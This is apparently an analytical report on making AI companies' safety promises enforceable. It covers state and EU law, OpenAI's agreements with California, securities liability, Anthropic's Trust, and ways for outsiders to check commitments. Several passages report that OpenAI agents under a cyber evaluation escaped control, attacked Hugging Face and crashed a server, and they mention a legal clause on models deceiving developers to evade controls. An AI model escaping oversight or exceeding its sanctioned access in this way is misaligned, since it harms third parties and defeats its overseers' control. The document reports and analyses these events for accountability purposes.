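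Such a promise is easier to make early. While nobody knows which company will win, each one gives up only a small chance of a huge payment and gains from the others' promises. A merge-and-assist clause would benefit from the same uncertainty, but there is less of it now than in 2020 because the leading companies have a better idea of who is ahead. The clause's trigger is also harder to write, because a panel would have to estimate how close a rival was to AGI before the rival got there, whereas accountants can measure profits after they are earned.

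OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces this provision, which appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles. Like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, the provision was weak because the parties could cancel it. Two AI companies could likewise cancel a merge-and-assist clause between them as the trigger approached.

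To prevent this, they could give a third party the right to enforce the clause and to refuse any change to it. OpenAI, for example, can't end its agreement with California without the state's consent. A regulator or charity could have the same role in a merge-and-assist contract if it didn't depend on either company for money.

### Disputes, investors and competition law

Even a good panel would face bitter disputes. The trailing company could withhold evidence, claim a secret breakthrough or insist that the leader's safety audit was too soft. The contract could let the panel draw conclusions from any refusal to provide evidence, and forbid the trailing company from starting a larger training run until the panel had ruled. The panel will still sometimes be wrong. If it triggers the clause too early, the trailing company gives up its business for nothing, and if it waits too long, its help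 may arrive after the leader has made its most dangerous decisions.

A merger would also concentrate power. The Charter commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and OpenAI promises to resist the same danger in the first of its newer principles. A company that combined the resources of two leading developers would be harder for governments, customers and its own evaluators to restrain. Non-voting shares and a ban on transferring weights would help a little. Under a more cautious clause, the trailing company would stop training and share its safety methods, but reserve its compute for outside researchers. The leader would then face one fewer competitor without doubling its resources.

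Investors could object that they paid for a company that intended to win. Their complaint would be weaker if the company had disclosed the clause before they bought their shares, so a developer that plans to sell stock should sign first. OpenAI's agreement with California already bars the new company's board from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues, but it is less certain whether a decision to stop competing counts as one. Fair payment would reduce investors' losses and give them less reason to sue.

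Competition law may be the hardest obstacle, because an agreement to stop competing is close to what it exists to prevent. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive does not excuse one by itself. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was unsafe. AI developers that agreed to cap their models' abilities might have to make a similar argument.

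The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A company that announces its own policy of matching rivals' safeguards, as Anthropic has, faces less risk than two companies that negotiate a joint slowdown. An agreement to use shared safety tests is easier to defend than one that limits what each company may build. A full merger would need its own review. Companies can ask the US Department of Justice how it would view a planned agreement before they sign it, and Congress could pass an exemption for safety agreements that a public agency supervises.

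A developer that blames competition law for its failure to cooperate should be able to show the draft agreement it wanted to sign and the request it sent to the department. Its lawyers could draft both in a few weeks. If the department refused, the company would have good evidence that the law, not its own reluctance, prevented cooperation.

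## Binding the company through law and ownership

A developer can make a safety promise enforceable without a deal with its rivals. A statute can punish the developer for breaking its own policy, or the developer can sign an agreement with a public authority. It can also repeat the promise to investors, who may sue if it was false, or give power over its board to people who don't profit from the business. All of these let someone outside management sue or refuse consent, but the company usually keeps more freedom than its announcements suggest.

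### Statutes that enforce a company's own policy

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the main duties fall on any company that took in more than $500 million in the previous year and has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

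The framework must cover capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. But the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and it can change or even weaken them at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can't lawfully ignore the framework in secret.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) shows the same limit in the current code.

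New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes nearly the same duties as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the two closer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A first violation can now cost a company $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law omits the outside audits included in earlier drafts.

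New York will still be stricter than California in some ways. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. An office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting rules. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with that office before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

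In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show the European Commission that it met the Act's requirements some other way. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a model's risks, or to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, a power that neither state law gives anyone.

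The last row of the table assumes a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of enforcement | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026, under the Act's timetable |
| Who can act | The Attorney General | The Attorney General, and the financial regulator over disclosure statements | The European Commission |
| Maximum fine for breaking the company's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company also breached the Act |
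| Maximum fine for misstatements | The same | The same | The same, for misleading answers to the Commission |
| What the company can change alone | Its framework, with published reasons | Its framework, with published reasons | Its framework, if it still meets the Act's requirements |
| The fine as a share of the year's revenue | About 10 minutes' worth | About 10 minutes' worth, then 32 | About 11 days' worth |

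A court could find many violations in one case, but this company would have to commit 1,500 of them before California's maximum fine matched Europe's. For the smallest company SB 53 covers, with revenue just over $500 million, one maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The bad publicity from a state lawsuit would probably worry either company more than the fine.

### How companies can comply by promising less

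These laws bind the company to a framework it writes itself, which gives it a reason to write a weak one. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's scaling policy. The newer document lacks the promise to stop development when a model reaches a critical capability, and it mostly covers models that outsiders can use. Under it, OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside testers.

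Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in documents separate from its scaling policy. A company that breaks its stricter, voluntary policy therefore may not have broken the framework that the state enforces. The ban on misleading statements could still apply, because it covers any statement a developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer could make its stronger promises enforceable by adopting its full voluntary policy as its legal framework. It would then risk a lawsuit whenever it fell short, which gives outsiders a reason to believe its promises.

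Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. The group couldn't ask a court to decide who was right, because only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. No injuries have been reported from the July attack on Hugging Face, so unless the damage exceeded $1 billion, the attack would be reportable only under the law's deception clause. That clause applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents were taking a hacking test at the time, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the clause applies.

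Developers may also learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which the framework rules would not cover. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The state laws also face a federal threat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. A successful challenge could stop a state from enforcing its law, though the order itself cannot repeal one.

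### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

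*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state also claims OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims. If California wins on the deception claim, a company's general assurances about safety will be enforceable even without a contract.

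Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, a remedy SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide. The state also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for some 240,000 misleading marketing communications. A company that repeats a false safety claim to millions of users could therefore owe far more than it would under SB 53.

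OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI's response since July has included detailed technical reports, stronger safeguards and a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri is right that other developers have had similar failures, but that is no defence to the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

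### OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have challenged the plan on behalf of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. They agreed not to oppose it in return for a list of undertakings. California's attorney general, Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that these would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". This agreement was already in place when California sued OpenAI.

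The most important undertaking requires OpenAI's board, on safety and security issues, to consider only the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. If delaying a model would cost shareholders $2 billion but reduce a small risk of catastrophe, OpenAI's directors would have to disregard that loss, which directors of an ordinary company could weigh against the risk.

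Directors who consider only the mission could still give weight to revenue. They might sincerely believe that humanity will fare better if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead takes revenue. They might then approve the same release as directors who cared about the share price.

The agreement also gives power to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General secured a promise that a contract would give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

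The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a takeover, or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not a veto. OpenAI only has to give advance notice before making material changes to the committee's authority. It also hasn't told the public which decisions it counts as "safety and security" decisions, so outsiders don't know how much either protection covers.

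Only the two states can enforce their agreements with OpenAI directly. A member of the public who thinks the company has broken its undertakings can complain to the states but has no contract with the company to enforce. OpenAI has defended this arrangement. When Elon Musk challenged the restructuring, the company argued that he was trying to "usurp" the attorneys general's authority (Swift, 2025, *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition*).

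### Has OpenAI kept the agreement?

In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain compared each undertaking with the public record. It judged or presumed OpenAI compliant with many of them. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not have to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

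These decisions look careless in hindsight, but they don't show that directors put profit ahead of the mission. Engineers may have made them without asking a director, and people can misjudge a risk for reasons unrelated to money. The duty concerns what directors think about, which is almost impossible to observe from outside. OpenAI could make compliance easier to check by recording the reasons for every major safety decision and giving the record to both states.

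The evidence about the safety committee is better. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had held up other releases, and that nobody had resisted. The committee has therefore used a real power, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why, or whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes.

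Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the capacity to do its job. Its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Apart from Kolter, every Foundation director also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026 a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. As of September it had not named one, and the two directors it had recently added to both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

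Pusateri's reply to the November lawsuit answers some of the campaign's concerns about monitoring, but none of the steps he listed would reveal what the directors considered or give the committee its own staff. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, made the much larger claim that it preserved "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). OpenAI could support that claim by publishing the contract that gives the committee its right of approval.

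The agreement may soon come under more strain, because OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition whose members include Economic Security California, wants Bonta to revisit the agreement before the sale. In a press release from the Economic Security Project, the coalition asks whether the Foundation's structure still protects against conflicts of interest. California would have the most influence before investors buy shares based on the existing terms.

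### Safety claims in a prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought those shares can sue if the filing misstated a material fact or omitted one they needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may be liable too, unless they show they checked the filing with reasonable care.

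Anthropic went public in November 2026, which brought its safety policy under these rules. It had stated in a filing for the offering that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Had the statement appeared only on the company's website, readers could only have accepted or rejected it. Investors could sue over it if it was still in the filing when the sale went ahead, it was material, and they could show that Anthropic either did not hold the expectation or had made the statement misleading by omitting facts.

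Under *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a sincere opinion isn't untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. But the protection Congress gave companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic had more reason to be careful with a forecast in its IPO filing than it will have in later reports.

Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share because the company claims in its prospectus that outsiders tested every model before release. A newspaper then reveals that outsiders tested only half the models, and the price falls to $70. The investor can claim $30, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. With 100 million such shares, the company could owe $3 billion, far more than a fine under SB 53.

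Now suppose the same news raises the price to $110 because investors are pleased that the company releases models faster than they thought. The investors have no loss to recover, even though the public is in more danger. Securities law protects investors from deception and helps everyone else only when unsafe conduct also lowers the share price.

After a company goes public, investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5 over deceptive statements in speeches, blog posts and interviews, but under this rule they must prove that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. The Securities and Exchange Commission can bring its own cases and seek fines and court orders. Both are unlikely to win a case over a claim such as "safety is central to everything we do", because courts tend to dismiss such claims as too vague for an investor to rely on.

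The company can still change its policy, and investors will have little ground for complaint if it warned them that it might. Its lawyers will probably advise it to add such warnings and remove exact promises. A developer that wanted to bind itself more tightly could instead report precise facts every year, such as how many frontier models it released and how many days outsiders had to test each one. The chief executive of a listed company must personally certify its annual report, so publishing a false number would be dangerous.

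### What shareholders want

Shareholders can make a company more honest about safety while pressing it to spend less on safety, because they gain from faster growth. Staff who own shares have the same interest. Karpf observes that Amodei's concern about AI wasn't strong enough to make him delay the IPO.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. They may therefore give up some profit for safety, or some safety for profit. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter because it excludes shareholders' financial interests from consideration.

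Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue Anthropic's directors for striking the balance badly. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must together own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A charity that worries about extinction could therefore gain the right to sue a listed company's directors by buying $2 million of its shares. It would struggle to win, because courts accept the directors' balance if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

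### The Trust and the Foundation

Anthropic has given some power over its board to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI has given some to its Foundation. Both bodies are supposed to put the mission first. The entries on how the Trust elects directors and who can enforce its terms come from material published in 2023 by Anthropic and the lawyers who designed the Trust.

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
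|---|---|---|
| Directors of the company | Elects a share that grows over time to a majority | Appoints all of them and can remove them |
| Outside reviewers | Must approve Anthropic's choice for Risk Reports, and can request a review | Has no stated role in choosing them |
| Releases | Must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being as dangerous | Its safety committee can halt them |
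| Safety policy | The board must consult the Trust about changes | Its committee oversees safety processes, but no published term requires its consent to a new Preparedness Framework |
| Independence | The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | All but one of its directors also sat on the company's board in September 2026 |
| Who can enforce its terms | Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

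The Foundation has more formal power than Anthropic's trustees, but nearly all the people who make its decisions also sit on the company's board. If that board approved a risky release, they would have to overrule themselves to object. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to disagree with management but have fewer ways to act on that disagreement.

The Trust's weakest power is over the scaling policy. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, so the board can adopt a change over the trustees' objections. The trustees could later replace directors they had elected, but that is a slow and drastic response to a change such as a weaker testing rule.

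Anthropic could make its safety policy more binding by requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to any change that weakens a safeguard or narrows a duty. It could still strengthen the policy immediately without that consent. The trustees could also settle disagreements about whether a revision weakens the policy. The company would lose some flexibility, and trustees with little technical knowledge might block a sensible update. But Anthropic would find it much harder to release itself from a promise, as it did with its pledge to pause.

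When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement, as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. A listed company has to file its charter publicly, so outsiders can check which powers over directors the charter protects and what vote would change them.

Neglect has been a bigger problem for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework than rewriting. OpenAI committed to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but in September the text was 17 months old and didn't mention the committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework. The Foundation could set a deadline for the update and, if OpenAI missed it, refuse to approve any new frontier release until the update was finished.

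### When a company asks for regulation

AI companies also try to show they are serious about safety by supporting laws that would bind them. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation built on five principles. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the frontier as a whole. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress to regulate frontier AI.

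Public support for a bill usually costs a company very little. Suppose a law would cost a developer $1 billion, and the developer's support raises the chance that the law passes by one percentage point. The expected cost of that support is $10 million. If the law also burdened rivals so heavily that the developer gained $1.2 billion in new business, supporting it would be profitable even for a company that didn't care about safety.

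Karpf suspects Amodei of something like this. In Karpf's view, Amodei has consistently called only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. Amodei wants the law to require tests and audits that Anthropic already uses, so the company would have less to change than its competitors. The tests may still be a good idea, and somebody has to adopt a practice before others can copy it. But Amodei's support for these requirements is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a loss.

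His proposed speed limit is better evidence, because its wait of 60 to 90 days is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic has imposed on itself. The leading developer would seem to lose the most from such a rule, although it might welcome a law that slowed the companies behind it. The effect on the leader depends on the rule's exact terms, such as whether a company that is catching up would have to wait as long.

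Outsiders can compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private, although the records are incomplete. Quarterly federal lobbying reports list the company's spending and the bills it lobbied on, but not whether it supported a bill or which amendments it wanted. Letters to legislators are often more informative. The comparison should also include trade associations and political committees the company funds, because it can praise a bill while they try to defeat it.

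Between the earlier drafts and the final version of New York's law, legislators removed outside audits, and amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%. A developer that says it favours independent audits could let people test that claim by publishing what its lobbyists told New York's legislators and governor about those provisions. A record of fighting for the audits would be strong evidence in its favour, while silence or a request to remove them would be a reason to give its speeches less weight.

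A developer can go further and follow a bill's rules before Congress passes it. The company could sign a contract with a public authority to obey the bill's strictest provisions for two years, whatever happens to the bill. The contract would constrain the company immediately, so nobody could say that it supported the bill only because it expected the bill to fail.

### Should the industry set its own pace?

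Karpf's deeper objection is that he thinks it is a mistake to let an industry shape the system that regulates it, even if every company lobbies honestly and its leaders have good intentions. Bank supervisors have the government's power behind them. Karpf expects evaluators without that power to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

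Karpf also argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. If evaluators earned similar salaries instead, he expects the money would come from people deeply invested in the company. A public agency could pay competitive salaries without relying on any one company's goodwill if it charged every developer a compulsory fee.

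Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by asking for legislation rather than leaving the matter to companies. Anthropic similarly concedes in its scaling policy that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. But companies have most of the data and many of the experts, so legislators will depend on them for advice, which Karpf worries will turn into control.

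Legislators can reduce that danger by employing their own technical staff, publishing the companies' proposed amendments and hearing from critics who take no money from AI companies. Regulators can also use powers they already have. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause. A developer that sincerely supports regulation should cooperate with such cases, including those against itself.

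## Checking whether promises were kept

Journalists, researchers and customers usually can't demand a company's records the way a regulator can, so they have to judge whether a promise was kept from what the company publishes and what its staff or auditors disclose. They can still judge this well if they start on the day the company makes the promise.

### A procedure for outsiders

1. Save the exact wording. Keep a dated copy, put another in a public web archive, and note which legal entity made the promise.
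2. Split the promise into single duties. For each one, write down who must do what, to which models, by what date and on what condition.
3. Before the date arrives, write down what evidence would show that the company had performed the duty, and what would show that it hadn't.
4. Check the original document regularly. Record every change, with its date, the old words, the new words and the reason the company gave.
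5. When the date passes, give each duty one verdict and put the evidence beside it.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a duty applies. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House that covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. If a company that trails the leaders releases its strongest model yet, only the September wording covers it. A checker working from a news summary would probably miss this difference.

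Writing down the required evidence in advance stops checkers from being lenient with companies they like and harsh with others. It also exposes promises that nobody could check, while there is still time to ask the company for better ones.

The table gives verdicts for an invented company that promised to test all its models and publish the results by 31 January.

| Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|
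| Kept | It published results for every model on 30 January |
| Broken | It published on 3 February, or left out a model |
| Revised | On 20 January, it moved the date to 31 March |
| Broken, then revised | On 5 February, it moved the date to 31 March |
| Not enough evidence | It published results for its released models, and nobody outside knows whether it has others |

Revising a promise isn't a breach if the company reserved the right to revise it, but checkers should count revisions and note which ones weakened the promise. If a company has weakened five promises just before they fell due, nobody should rely on its next one, even though it broke none of them.

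Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose a checker starts with a 50% estimate that a company kept a promise. If 80% of companies that keep such a promise publish proof, and those that break it publish nothing, silence lowers the estimate to about 17% (0.1 ÷ 0.6). If security worries mean that only 20% of those that keep it publish proof, silence lowers the estimate only to about 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9). So silence should count heavily against a company that would normally have published proof, but much less against one that promised to guard its model weights and won't explain how.

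### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. The eight commitments ranged from red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) to watermarking, and none specified what would count as fulfilment. The researchers therefore used the commitments' own wording to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

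The researchers made 480 judgements, one for each company and indicator. For each, they searched the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. They gave one point if they found enough documentation to show that the company had done what it promised, and zero if they didn't.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024 and so had about five months to produce evidence. The average was 53% in Wang and colleagues' preprint and 54% in their published version. The six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

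The 16 companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, which is about eight of the 48 points available across three indicators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

That result reflects only what the companies disclosed about their security, so a company with excellent security and no public account of it would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Some of the zeros went to companies that mostly don't develop models and had few weights to protect.

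The opposite error is just as possible. One indicator asks whether the company advances AI safety research, and a company could earn that point by publishing good papers while breaking a specific pledge to its safety team, as OpenAI reportedly did with its pledge of compute. The researchers left out leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. This is fair to the companies, but it excludes the kind of evidence that exposed OpenAI's shortfall.

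The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet each part and what they changed because of the commitment. A checker could ask for such a report even if the commitment doesn't require one.

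### Company rankings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes a broader ranking called the AI Safety Index. Its December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including existential safety. The institute gathered public documents and sent the companies a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts gave the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba) received grades in the D range. No company did better than a D on existential safety.

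Experts can notice when a safety policy is badly reasoned, which a yes-or-no indicator can't measure. But another panel might grade the same evidence differently, and a company that fills in the questionnaire gives the panel more to credit than one that ignores it. The institute has also called for a halt to developing superintelligence, so readers who disagree may want to check its choice of indicators.

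An overall grade can hide a failing grade in existential safety. Suppose the six areas count equally, and a company gets a B, worth 3 points, in five of them and an F, worth 0, in existential safety. Its average is 15 ÷ 6, or 2.5, which is roughly a C+. Outsiders interested in extinction risk should look first at the existential safety grade and the evidence behind it.

A ranking also measures something different from compliance. A company that promised very little and kept its word could rank below one that promised a lot and broke some of its promises. Grades go out of date quickly, too. The December 2025 grades came before Anthropic dropped its pause promise and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

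### What employees can add

Employees know about conduct that their companies never disclose and that a study of company publications would therefore miss. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives wanted faster testing, and the tests lacked appropriate security checks.

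Companies can suppress such evidence. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. His refusal made his criticism more believable, because few people would accept such a loss to say something they didn't believe. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report, and Altman said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

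The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed.

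California's SB 53 turned part of this into law. Developers can't use contracts or retaliation to stop safety staff from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives.

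These special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to find a falsified log would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. That law may not cover a report that the company broke a stricter voluntary policy. This is another reason for a developer to adopt that policy as its legal framework. Neither law offers much protection to someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

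The federal Sarbanes–Oxley Act also bars companies listed on a stock exchange from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. The law has covered Anthropic since it listed in November, so an employee there who reported a false safety claim in a securities filing could rely on it. In Europe, the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

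The companies' own published protections vary a good deal.

| Company | Published protection |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published its full policy on raising concerns in October 2024, including an anonymous hotline |
| Anthropic | Its October 2024 scaling policy promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, and no contract terms that discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public |
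| Google | A general code of conduct that bans retaliation, and an anonymous helpline |
| Meta | A general code of conduct that bans retaliation, and an anonymous reporting line |
| xAI | Its August 2025 risk framework provides protection for staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety |

xAI's wording is the narrowest, since a missed testing deadline is rarely an imminent threat. Anthropic's is the most directly tied to its safety promises, though it had problems of its own. It admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that it wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns. Meta has enforced such a clause. In 2025 it persuaded an arbitrator to order a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to stop promoting a critical memoir.

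A company could improve on all of these by letting staff take confidential information to a named outside evaluator, and by publishing each year how many safety reports it received and how many led to a change. Outsiders could then see whether staff actually use the reporting channel.

So many people at competing companies signed the 2026 employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that worry about the pace of development must extend well beyond the safety teams. But signing a popular letter is much less risky than reporting one's own employer, and the letter is about the industry's pace, so it doesn't show whether a particular company kept its promises.

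An anonymous staff survey could help check whether a company kept a promise. Suppose a company has promised not to use a new model for capabilities research for 14 days, and an outside evaluator asks 1,000 employees whether they have seen anyone break the rule. To protect them, the evaluator has each employee toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether any single "yes" came from the coin or from seeing a violation. About 500 people will say yes because of the coin. If 540 say yes in total, then roughly 40 of the 500 who answered truthfully, or 8%, saw someone break the rule.

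Chance makes that figure imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 14%, and several people may have seen the same breach. The result would still justify a search of the access records, and no employee would have taken a risk by answering.

### The White House accord

The newest promises suit this procedure because most of their dates haven't arrived yet. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page text calls for four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee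 of the board.

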